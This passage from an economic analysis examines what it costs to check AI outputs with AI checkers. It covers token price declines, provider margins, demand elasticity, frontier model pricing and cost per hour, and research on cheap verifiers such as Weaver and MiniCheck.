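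Techniques that speed up output, such as speculative decoding, matter a great deal for checks with reasoning, where output makes up 84% of the cost. They barely change the cost of the short check, where output makes up only 13% without caching. A forecast of the price of checking therefore has to state how much the checker reasons.

### How much each cause has contributed

Gundlach and colleagues split the 2024–2025 price decline among algorithms, hardware and competition. They start with open-weight models, because competition among providers should keep those models' prices close to the cost of the chips. Prices of record-setting open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mock AIME. They then divide by the fall in hardware prices and get about 3-fold a year, which they credit to algorithms. This implies that hardware contributed roughly 1.5-fold a year.

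The paper estimates the effect of competition by comparing the price declines of proprietary and open-weight models. A rough version of this calculation divides the rate of decline for all record-setting models by the rate for open-weight models. Prices for all record-setting models fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on the mock AIME, which leaves a factor of 1.2 for competition on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on the mock AIME. The intervals around all four rates are wide and overlap, so the true contribution of competition could be close to nothing or larger than either figure.

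The 3-fold figure is also less certain than it looks. "Algorithms" here means everything except hardware and competition, including better training data and distillation. If providers of open-weight models cut their own profits during the period, that also counts as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an experimental estimate that energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant, which is only about 1.8-fold a year if that is the total for two years.

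### Which causes can continue

Shrinking margins are the easiest cause to judge. A provider that charges twice its costs can halve its price only once by giving up its profit. If prices fall 5-fold a year, that halving accounts for only about five months of the decline. After that, competition can keep prices close to costs, but it can't lower them further unless costs fall too.

Hardware can keep improving for longer, but at 1.5-fold a year, making a check 100 times cheaper would take more than eleven years. Customers also benefit only if the price of a chip-hour reflects the improvement. When chips are scarce, their owners can keep the gain by charging more.

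Most of the decline therefore has to come from algorithms, and algorithmic progress needs new ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that researchers can find each idea only once, and that they have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data. It estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^1.07, or roughly 2. At that rate, a 3-fold efficiency gain each year requires cumulative effort to grow about 2.8-fold a year. The paper's 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the required growth could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 11-fold a year.

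Few industries could increase research that fast by hiring people, but AI companies might if their models do more of the research. In 49% of the paper's simulations, AI progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. But estimates of past efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so progress could also slow markedly.

If algorithms and hardware both keep improving at their recent rates and margins stop shrinking, prices will fall about 4.5-fold a year. A check that costs 100 times too much would then become affordable in about three years. If only algorithms keep improving, at 3-fold a year, it would take a little over four years.

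### Token prices and chip rents in 2026

Prices in 2026 give some evidence of whether the decline can last, because chips became more expensive that year. The best available price records come from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers pay. In Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025), the average price fell from $10 per million tokens in early 2024 to $2.50 in March 2025. A year later it was a little over $1.

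Averages like these depend on which models people choose, and in early 2026 customers were paying more for some models. A volume-weighted index of token prices from the data company Silicon Data doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported this as a doubling of spending, but the index measures the average price per token, so it would rise if customers moved to more expensive models, even if no provider changed its prices. Some list prices were also rising. The venture capitalist Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Google's price for flagship output rose from $1.50 to $12 per million tokens over four generations.

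Silicon Data's price index then fell from a peak of $2.07 in late May to below $1 in October, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). Ramp's index fell 48% from a February peak of $1.22. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* had earlier put the peak at $1.15 in March, so the exact size of the fall depends on the version of the data. Prices kept falling into the autumn, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist, reports a further 21% drop in a single month.

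A price war explains part of the fall. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model at the time, by 80%, and that Anthropic announced its own cuts in August. Between the start of August and early September, the average price Ramp's customers paid fell 38% for OpenAI's models, to 48 cents, and 22% for Anthropic's, to 90 cents. Chinese developers were also cutting prices to compete with each other.

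Customers were also moving to cheaper models. Ramp found that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45% during August, and heard from businesses that had made mid-tier models the company-wide default. This shift probably accounts for only a small part of the price drop. At April rates of $1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, it would lower the average price by about 4%. Switching from OpenAI's most expensive models to its cheapest would have a larger effect.

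Caching also lowers the average price. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a platform through which developers buy access to many models, told Phillips that agents increasingly reuse stored text during long tasks. When cheap cached tokens make up more of the total, the average price falls even if list prices stay the same. A checker that reads each document once does not benefit from that part of the decline.

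Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that the price of renting GPUs rose over the year while token prices fell. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that rents rose that November by 4.4% for Nvidia's older A100 chip, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the newer B200. EconoTimes doesn't name the source of its figures, but their direction agrees with Phillips.

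Cheaper chip-hours therefore can't explain the 2026 price cuts. Either each chip served more tokens or providers' margins shrank. By the cost formula, if rents rose 10% while token prices fell 48%, a provider could keep its margin only by serving 2.1 times as many tokens per chip-hour. That increase over the eight months from late February to late October is about 3-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues credit to algorithms. The price cuts are therefore compatible with steady margins, although caching and cheaper models complicate the comparison.

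### Whether prices cover costs

PitchBook argues that when a provider cuts prices without better hardware or busier chips, the cut comes out of its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. If providers sell tokens below cost, today's prices are a poor guide to what checking will cost later.

Anthropic's accounts give the best evidence, because the company filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a planned stock-market listing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Most of the revenue came from selling tokens, according to *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026), so the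 accounts are relevant to token prices.

The loss does not show that Anthropic sells tokens below cost. It includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, and without them the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Comparing revenue with computing costs is more useful. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third.

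Sacra warns that this ratio is not a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers. Total computing spending was 58 cents per dollar of third-quarter revenue, so the computing used to serve customers must have cost less than that. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. Both figures imply that Anthropic's customers as a group pay more than the cost of the computing they use. The accounts don't show the margin on each model, so some products may still lose money.

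Anthropic's margin leaves little room for price cuts. If the company cut all its prices by 42% and sold the same number of tokens, its revenue would only just cover its third-quarter computing bill. Prices that fall 5-fold a year would drop by 42% in about four months.

The fall in the ratio fits the rise in chip rents. Anthropic attributes it mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, about half of its computing and infrastructure spending for the quarter. These contracts cost significantly more than its long-term ones. The company has also signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Long contracts protect it from rising rents but fix much of its costs in advance. If token prices keep falling 5-fold a year, each chip-hour it has agreed to buy must serve five times as many tokens each year as the year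 before to bring in the same revenue.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Those costs include research and training, so OpenAI could lose that much even if it sold every token at a profit. The loss does mean that investors are paying for part of the research that makes models cheaper. If they stopped, existing models could stay cheap, but new efficiency gains would probably come more slowly.

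Phillips says the industry's prices are increasingly below its costs. That may be true when costs include data centres and the development of future models. But the cost of serving an existing model matters more to someone who wants to run a checker, and current prices appear to cover that cost, based on Anthropic's figures.

### Cheaper tokens lead to more tokens

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Engines that needed less coal per job made many more jobs worth doing. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and people in the AI industry often cite it to argue that falling token prices will raise total spending.

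Whether spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price falls by a factor of D and the elasticity is ε, then

new spending = old spending × D^(ε − 1)

With an elasticity of 2, halving the price doubles spending. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles use and spending stays the same. Below 1, spending falls, although use may still grow.

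Token use on OpenRouter responded less to falling prices late in 2026 than it had earlier in the year. Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, use of paid tokens rose 44-fold while the average price fell 83%, so spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). These figures imply an elasticity of about 2.1 for the whole period. By OpenRouter's own measure, elasticity was 5.5 between April and June but only 1.2 from October to mid-November. In the latest four-week comparison, use rose 39% and spending hardly changed.

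Flat spending during a price drop corresponds to an elasticity of about 1, so the figures don't support the claim in *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) that the elasticity is falling ever closer to zero. At zero, people would use no more tokens than before. Kedrosky rightly cautions that OpenRouter covers only part of the market and that many of its users are developers who want the newest models.

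Ramp's broader sample of businesses shows a similar slowdown. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that average monthly token spending rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, and that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Phillips reports that by August and September, token use was still rising but spending was flat. In October, AI spending rose only 1.65%. Budgets may be part of the reason. A company that spends a fixed amount on tokens will use twice as many when the price halves, which is an elasticity of 1.

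None of these figures isolates the effect of price, because use also grew as models improved and agents could take on longer tasks. OpenAI's temporary discount on two of its models in July and August 2026 comes closer to an experiment. Daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold for the mid-tier Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at its list price. But OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that most of the gain in market share came from other companies' models. Much of the increase was therefore users switching suppliers, which doesn't add to the amount of text that needs checking.

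Token counts also overstate the growth in outputs. An agent may read the same cached file dozens of times and write thousands of reasoning tokens to produce one change to a program, but a reviewer needs to check only the change. The counts also include tokens used for checking. A 44-fold rise in tokens could therefore mean a much smaller rise in the number of documents, answers and code changes that someone has to trust.

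Still, some of the new tokens become new outputs, and this raises the cost of handling false alarms more than it raises the token bill. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 outputs a day at 5 cents each. As in the earlier example, 2% of the outputs are wrong, the checker flags 10% of the correct ones, and each false alarm costs $5 of someone's time. The firm pays $50 a day for tokens and $490 for 98 false alarms. If the price of a check then falls tenfold and the number of outputs rises tenfold, the firm still pays $50 a day for tokens, but the false alarms cost $4,900.

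## What the most capable models cost to use

If checkers have to keep pace with the newest models, whether checking is affordable depends on the frontier cost, which is the cost of doing a task with the most capable model available at the time. Suppose a check costs ten times what a firm will pay. If the frontier cost falls fivefold a year, the check will be affordable after about 17 months. If it rises threefold a year, the check will cost 30 times what the firm will pay after one year and 90 times after two.

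The cost of using the most capable model is its price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses. That price has both risen and fallen, while the number of tokens has mostly risen.

### List prices in December 2026

The table shows standard prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Pricing* page, OpenAI's price lists and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The last column gives the cost of checking a 10,000-token document if the checker writes 10,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token verdict.

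| Company | Model | Input | Output | One check with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.49 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.25 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.006 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.006 |
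| Google | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | $4 | $20 | $0.25 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | $0.18 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $0.09 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | $0.02 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 80 times as much for their best model as for their cheapest. Anthropic's range was narrower about a year earlier, in its October 2025 price list. Its newest small model, Haiku 5.5, costs a tenth as much as Haiku 4.5 did then, while the price of its top model has fallen by a little under half from Opus 4.1's $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens.

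The top price did not fall steadily either. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed the newer Opus models at $5 and $25, and a new, more capable model, Fable 5, at $10 and $50. Fable 5.1 had the same base price in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Fable 5.2 was then priced at $8 and $40. A firm that always used Anthropic's best model therefore paid an output price of $75, then $25, then $50, then $40.

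Google's flagship prices have risen. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until the end of November, when a promotion ended and both prices doubled. The output price is now $20, up from the $12 that Google's flagship had reached when Tunguz described its rising price.

A buyer may not need the top model. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5, which costs half as much as Fable 5.2, for most everyday coding and knowledge work. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of projects to a professional standard and Opus 5.5 completed 21.3%. But Opus 5.5 did slightly better on one of Anthropic's knowledge-work comparisons.

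The price of a check also depends on how soon someone needs it. OpenAI charges $20 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra in batches, $40 at the standard rate and $120 in its fastest mode, which will cost $240 from March 2027. A chatbot that checks each answer before showing it can't use the batch rate, because batch results take too long.

A cheap model can cost more to use when the document is long. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper in PDF form takes about 125,000. Reading that paper with Haiku 5.5 costs 6 cents, when it would cost a little over 1 cent at the lower rate. Reading it with Fable 5.2 costs $1.

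Caching has become much cheaper for the top models. Rereading stored text cost $1 per million tokens with Fable 5 and costs $0.20 with Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price. If a checker asks 20 questions about the same paper without caching, reading the paper 20 times with Fable 5.2 costs $20. With caching, it costs $1.25 to read and store the paper and 2.5 cents to reread it for each of the other 19 questions, or about $1.73 in total, as long as each question comes within five minutes of the last. The cost of checking one document thoroughly with a frontier model has therefore fallen much faster than the headline price.

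### Flagship prices have no clear trend

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compiled 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted the models into cheap, mid-range and flagship tiers, and fitted an exponential curve to the input prices in each tier. The half-life is the time a price takes to halve. R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of price that the date explains.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Prices in fit | Half-life (years) | Decline factor per year | R² |
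|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 | 1.9 | 0.192 |
| Mid-tier | $0.50–$5 | 25 | 1.55 | 1.6 | 0.307 |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 12 | 3.59 | 1.2 | 0.031 |

Even the fastest of these rates is far below the 5- to 10-fold decline that Gundlach and colleagues found for a fixed level of ability. Du instead measures how the price of each class of product changes as better models replace older ones, so a firm that buys the current flagship every year is paying for a better product each time.

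Du attributes the lack of a trend in flagship prices to a premium for reasoning. In four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. The ratio ranged from 83 in the quarter when OpenAI released o1-preview to about 0.5 in the quarter when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for o1. Du concludes that the premium came from market power, since no firm could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to provide. This assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit at that price.

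The fitted rates are weak evidence of how prices changed. The date explains less than a third of the variation in price in any tier, and only 3% among flagships. With 12 prices and an R² of 0.03, the flagship slope is only about 0.6 standard errors from zero, so the data are compatible with rising prices as well as falling ones. Du nonetheless reports that prices fell in all three tiers in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data, which is hard to reconcile with such a weak fit.

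Defining tiers by price is also a problem because a model that gets cheap enough leaves its tier. If Du had applied the cut-offs strictly, no mid-tier price could have fallen more than tenfold. Du seems to have sorted the models more loosely. The mid-tier series begins in June 2020, when GPT-3 cost $60, and Du's example of a mid-tier decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, although both prices belong in the flagship tier. The economy curve starts at $1.96, almost four times that tier's ceiling. Putting expensive early models in the lower tiers makes prices there appear to fall faster, and removes those models from the flagship series.

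Still, neither Du's result nor the price lists give any reason to expect the token price of the best model to fall several-fold a year.

### The best models use more tokens

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model had the highest score at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and the mock AIME. They explain that this cost can rise even as token prices fall. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next gain in accuracy takes 100 times as much computation, the cost of the best result rises 10-fold.

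A model that uses more tokens can cost more to run even when the list price stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from Anthropic, each cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but only the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write reasoning tokens. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that measures models' performance and cost, paid $81 to run a group of popular benchmarks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $1,485 to run them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 18 times as much.

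Running seven benchmarks cost $109 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which used about 5.5 million tokens, and $2,767 with its o1, which generated more than 44 million. o1 cost 25 times as much because it used 8 times as many tokens and each token cost about 3 times as much on average. Smaller reasoning models were much cheaper than o1, at $345 for o3-mini on its highest setting and $141 for o1-mini.

An annual rise of 3- to 18-fold can't continue for long. At that rate, a run that costs $1 today would cost between $27 and about $5,800 in three years, and most buyers would settle for a weaker model well before then. The estimate also depends on very few models. Seven set a new high score on GPQA Diamond, and five did on each of the other benchmarks. Companies introduced reasoning models during the period the data cover, so much of the rise may come from that single change in how models work.

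Some evidence suggests that token use has since grown more slowly. A benchmark evaluation of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 used 87 million output tokens, according to Value The Markets' *The Financial Implications of Benchmarking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. At $50 per million, the output would have cost $4,350. That is about twice as many tokens as o1 used more than a year earlier, at about 1.6 times the cost. The benchmarks probably differed, so the comparison is very rough. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries.

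High running costs also make it expensive to test how good a checker is. Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models ($433 each) and about $2,400 testing more than 80 other models (at most $30 each). Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, but that some models cost thousands of dollars. In an extreme case they cite from 2024, OpenAI's o3 on a high setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

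Cottier, who led Epoch AI's 2025 price study, estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely testing of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year.

### How much of the progress came from spending more

Some of the rise in benchmark scores reflects better models and some reflects bigger bills. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two by fitting this equation with and without the cost term:

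ln(s / (1 − s)) = α + β · t + γ · ln(cost of run) + error

The coefficient β measures how fast the share of questions answered correctly rises per year. For models on the price-performance frontier of GPQA Diamond, β was 1.30 without the cost term and 0.68 with it. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. About half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending.

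That share depends on which models are included. Among the seven that set a new high score, β was 1.00 with or without the cost term, so spending explained no progress beyond what the date explained. Comparing the 1.00 for those seven with the cost-adjusted 0.68 gives a share of about one third. None of these results shows that spending caused the improvement, because newer models differ in many other ways.

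Spending mattered less on the other two benchmarks, with the highest scores rising only 12% faster than cost-adjusted scores on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on the mock AIME. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that models improved at code and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error and doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. On the mock AIME, models that cost 10 cents to run matched the scores of $1 models after about three months.

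For a firm that can't afford a frontier checker, the length of this delay matters more than the price of frontier models. If cheap models catch up in three months, the firm can check its outputs with a model almost as capable as the latest ones at a tenth of the cost. On GPQA Diamond, however, scores plateaued for models under a fixed cost limit, so checks that depend on expert scientific knowledge may benefit less from waiting than checks of code or calculations.

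### The cost of an hour's work

Ord proposed a measure of whether a frontier model is expensive compared with a person, which the cost of running a benchmark does not show. The measure uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time.

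In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides the cost of a task at a model's horizon by the length of the horizon. This gives an hourly rate for the model's work, where the hours are the time a human would need for the task. If task lengths and costs both triple each year, the hourly rate stays the same. If costs grow faster than task lengths, the longest tasks a model can do become less competitive with human labour over time.

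Ord worked from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with its budget. At first, the horizon grows more than proportionally to the budget, but later the curve flattens. Ord marks the point where the hourly rate is lowest as the model's "sweet spot", and also marks a "saturation point", beyond which a 10% larger budget extends the horizon by less than 1%.

At the task lengths where they are cheapest per hour, models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limit of their abilities, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical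 use of agents to fall increasingly behind what METR's tests show is possible.

METR's records of individual runs let us compare more directly what a model and a person cost for the same task. A run's cost is roughly its token count multiplied by the model's token price. In successful runs on tasks close to each model's horizon, recent frontier models cost a median of about 3% as much as a person. This percentage shows no upward trend from older models to newer ones.

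The two results differ because Ord divides a budget by a horizon. Suppose a model can do tasks that take a person one, two and four hours, always for $1 per hour of human work. To let it finish the longest tasks, the tester has to allow $4 per task. Because the model fails many of the long tasks, its 50% horizon might be only 1.6 hours. Dividing $4 by 1.6 gives $2.50 an hour, although no task cost more than $1 an hour.

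In METR's data the gap is much larger, because some successful long runs are very expensive. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. Across models, dividing budget by horizon gives hourly rates 9 to 64 times the median cost of the runs. Because this error varies so much between models, it can produce a false trend or hide a real one.

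Ord anticipated part of this problem, warning that OpenAI's newer reasoning models might be several times cheaper than METR had estimated, because METR based its estimates on the prices of o1, an unusually expensive model. Much of the upward trend comes from two of these newer models, o3 and GPT-5. Ord also asked for an analysis with more models and a plot of hourly cost against release date. The run-by-run figures provide much of this and are the better evidence on whether hourly costs are rising.

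The 3% figure probably understates the cost of reliable work. It includes only successful runs, and a model is more likely to succeed on tasks that happen to be easy for their length. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, paying for both would raise the figure to about 6% per success. Including failures raises the median substantially for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but changes it little for most other models. The token counts don't separate input from output, so the calculation uses the average of the input and output prices. METR also ran different models with different supporting software, which makes their costs harder to compare.

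In the same data, models seem to have improved almost as fast under tight spending limits as with no limit. A model's affordable horizon is the longest task it has at least a 50% chance of completing within a set fraction of the human cost. Since the start of 2024, this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending is unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second (about 3%) of human cost. Tighter caps exclude some models, so the estimates for those caps rest on fewer data points.

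The cost of each task can rise steeply even if the cost ratio stays constant. At 3% of $120 an hour, a two-hour task costs $7.20. If the horizon doubles every three months, the same line of models will be doing 32-hour tasks a year later, at about $115 each. Both the cost and the amount of work per task will have risen 16-fold. Longer tasks can't explain the rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because benchmark questions stay the same length. There, higher spending accompanied higher scores on the same questions.

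Whether a frontier checker is affordable therefore depends on what it replaces. If a review would take a person an hour, a model that does it for 3% of $120 costs $3.60. This estimate is rough because METR's tasks involve doing software work more than reviewing it. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and the model performs like the earlier checker, catching 80% of errors and wrongly flagging 10% of correct outputs, with each false flag costing $5. A $3.60 check is then worth buying if catching an error saves more than about $256. A person who was no more accurate and charged $120 would be worth hiring only if catching an error saved more than about $7,500. Frontier models therefore already make checking affordable when catching an error saves an amount between those two figures. Most everyday text is worth far less than $256 to correct, so checking it requires a much cheaper model.

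## Experiments on how cheaply an output can be checked

Some answers are much easier to check than to find, which the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* calls the asymmetry of verification. Solving a sudoku takes many attempts, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes. A short program can do this check without a language model, so token prices don't affect the cost of checking.

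Code can be cheap to check if someone writes tests for it first. The tests take time to write, but a computer can then run them on any number of solutions for almost nothing, so the saving is largest when many outputs share the same tests.

A translation costs nearly as much to check as to produce, because the checker has to compare two texts sentence by sentence. At the $3 and $15 token prices used earlier, translating a 10,000-token document costs 18 cents. Checking the translation costs from 6.5 cents for a short verdict to 21 cents with 10,000 reasoning tokens.

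A claim about a large collection of text can cost far more to check than to write. "The reviews do not mention any vegan options" is a short sentence, but checking it can mean reading all 1,609 reviews of a restaurant, or about 230,000 tokens. *Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 claims about collections of reviews and customer-service conversations. Having Claude Opus 4.6 judge every item separately cost an average of $15.88 per claim.

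The essay also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it. If this is true, models will improve fastest at work that is already cheap to check, and a growing share of their errors will be in work that is expensive to check.

### Writing more answers or checking the ones you have

Money spent on a checker could instead be spent on other ways to get a better answer. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared a reasoning checker with majority voting at the same computing budget. In majority voting, a model solves a problem many times and a program picks the most common final answer. With the checker, the model writes fewer solutions, then reasons about whether each one is correct. A program averages the verdicts on each solution and picks the solution with the highest average.

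If the model writes S solutions, checks each one V times and uses λ times as many tokens for a check as for a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

cost = S × (1 + λV)

Earlier studies had compared checking with voting at equal numbers of solutions. This ignored the compute used for checks and made checking look efficient. A checker that judged each solution 32 times matched voting while using a quarter as many solutions. But Singhi and colleagues allowed each of those checks twice as many tokens as a solution, so a solution with 32 checks took 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one.

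The next table shows how much more computing the checker needed than voting did at its best. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems.

| Model | Test | To match voting | To beat voting | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Almost double |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to check | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
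| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA Diamond | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. The crossover comes at eight times that budget, or the cost of roughly 1,000 solutions per problem, which is far more than most users would pay for. Some of the gains beyond that point are just 1.7% and 2.5%, which amount to one or two problems because the MATH experiments used 128 problems and the GPQA Diamond experiment used 64.

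The checker was most useful on hard problems, where it improved on voting by up to 30%. A model trained to check needed up to 16 times less computing than the same model that was only instructed to check, so better checkers could move the crossover to a lower budget.

These results don't show that checking is poor value in general. Voting works only when a program can tell that two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays or code changes. Voting also doesn't help someone who receives a finished document and wants to know whether to trust it.

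Reasoning accounts for most of the computing a checker uses. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to read a solution once and output a score without reasoning. Scoring 32 solutions to a competition problem took 2% as much computing as writing them. A checker that reasons took about 76 times as much computing as the scorer, or over 50% more than writing the solutions.

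On AIME 2025, a single solution was right 51.9% of the time and a vote among 32 was right 66.6% of the time. Picking the solution with the highest score did worse than voting, at 60.8%. Combining the votes with the scores did best, at 69.1%, so scoring added 2.5 points to the vote at very little cost. The combination beat the reasoning checker at any budget below the cost of about 35 solutions. The reasoning checker did better at larger budgets because extra solutions no longer helped much.

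### Small checkers

Several strong checkers can be used to train a small one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that combines the scores of 33 open-weight checkers with up to 72 billion parameters each. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picked one. Across four benchmarks, Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for majority voting. Weaver came close to the highest possible score of 91.9%, the share of questions for which at least one of the 100 answers was right.

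Some of the 33 checkers are much worse than others, so Weaver has to estimate how far to trust each one. It does this mostly without an answer key, from how often pairs of checkers agree:

P(i and j both approve) = π·aᵢ·aⱼ + (1 − π)·bᵢ·bⱼ

Here π is the share of answers that are right, which the team estimated from a labelled 1% of the data. Checker i approves right answers at rate aᵢ and wrong ones at rate bᵢ. The 33 checkers form 528 pairs, which give more than enough equations to estimate the 66 unknown rates. The formula assumes that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added checker helped less than the last, partly because checkers share biases on hard questions.

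The team then trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. On GPQA Diamond, this model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while cutting the computing needed for checking by up to 99.97%. It added only 0.57% to the cost of writing the answers. But it was trained on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested on the other 20%, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a different kind of question.

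*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a 770-million-parameter model that judges whether a source document supports a claim. The paper reports that the model, trained on realistic errors written by GPT-4, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one 400th of the cost. Later comparisons found that MiniCheck performed about as well as GPT-4o. On about 3,000 human-labelled claims, MiniCheck was right 83.1% of the time and GPT-4o 84.3%, according to *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025). In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a version of MiniCheck scored at least as high as GPT-4o on eight of eleven datasets.

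Small checkers can lose this advantage on material unlike their training data, or when they must also produce explanations. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck judged only 69.2% of claims correctly in a test on financial documents, and that retraining on financial examples raised this to 75.6%. The small checker in *InFi-Check* (2026) reasons about each sentence and costs between a sixth and a third as much as large commercial models.

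MiniCheck needs someone to supply the source document. SAFE, another system from 2024, splits a long answer into separate facts and searches Google for evidence on each. At OpenAI's price of one cent per search, an answer with 40 facts would cost 40 cents in searches alone, assuming one search per fact. *FactAlign* (2024) used SAFE's method but searched Wikipedia instead to save money. Its counts of supported and unsupported facts still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82.

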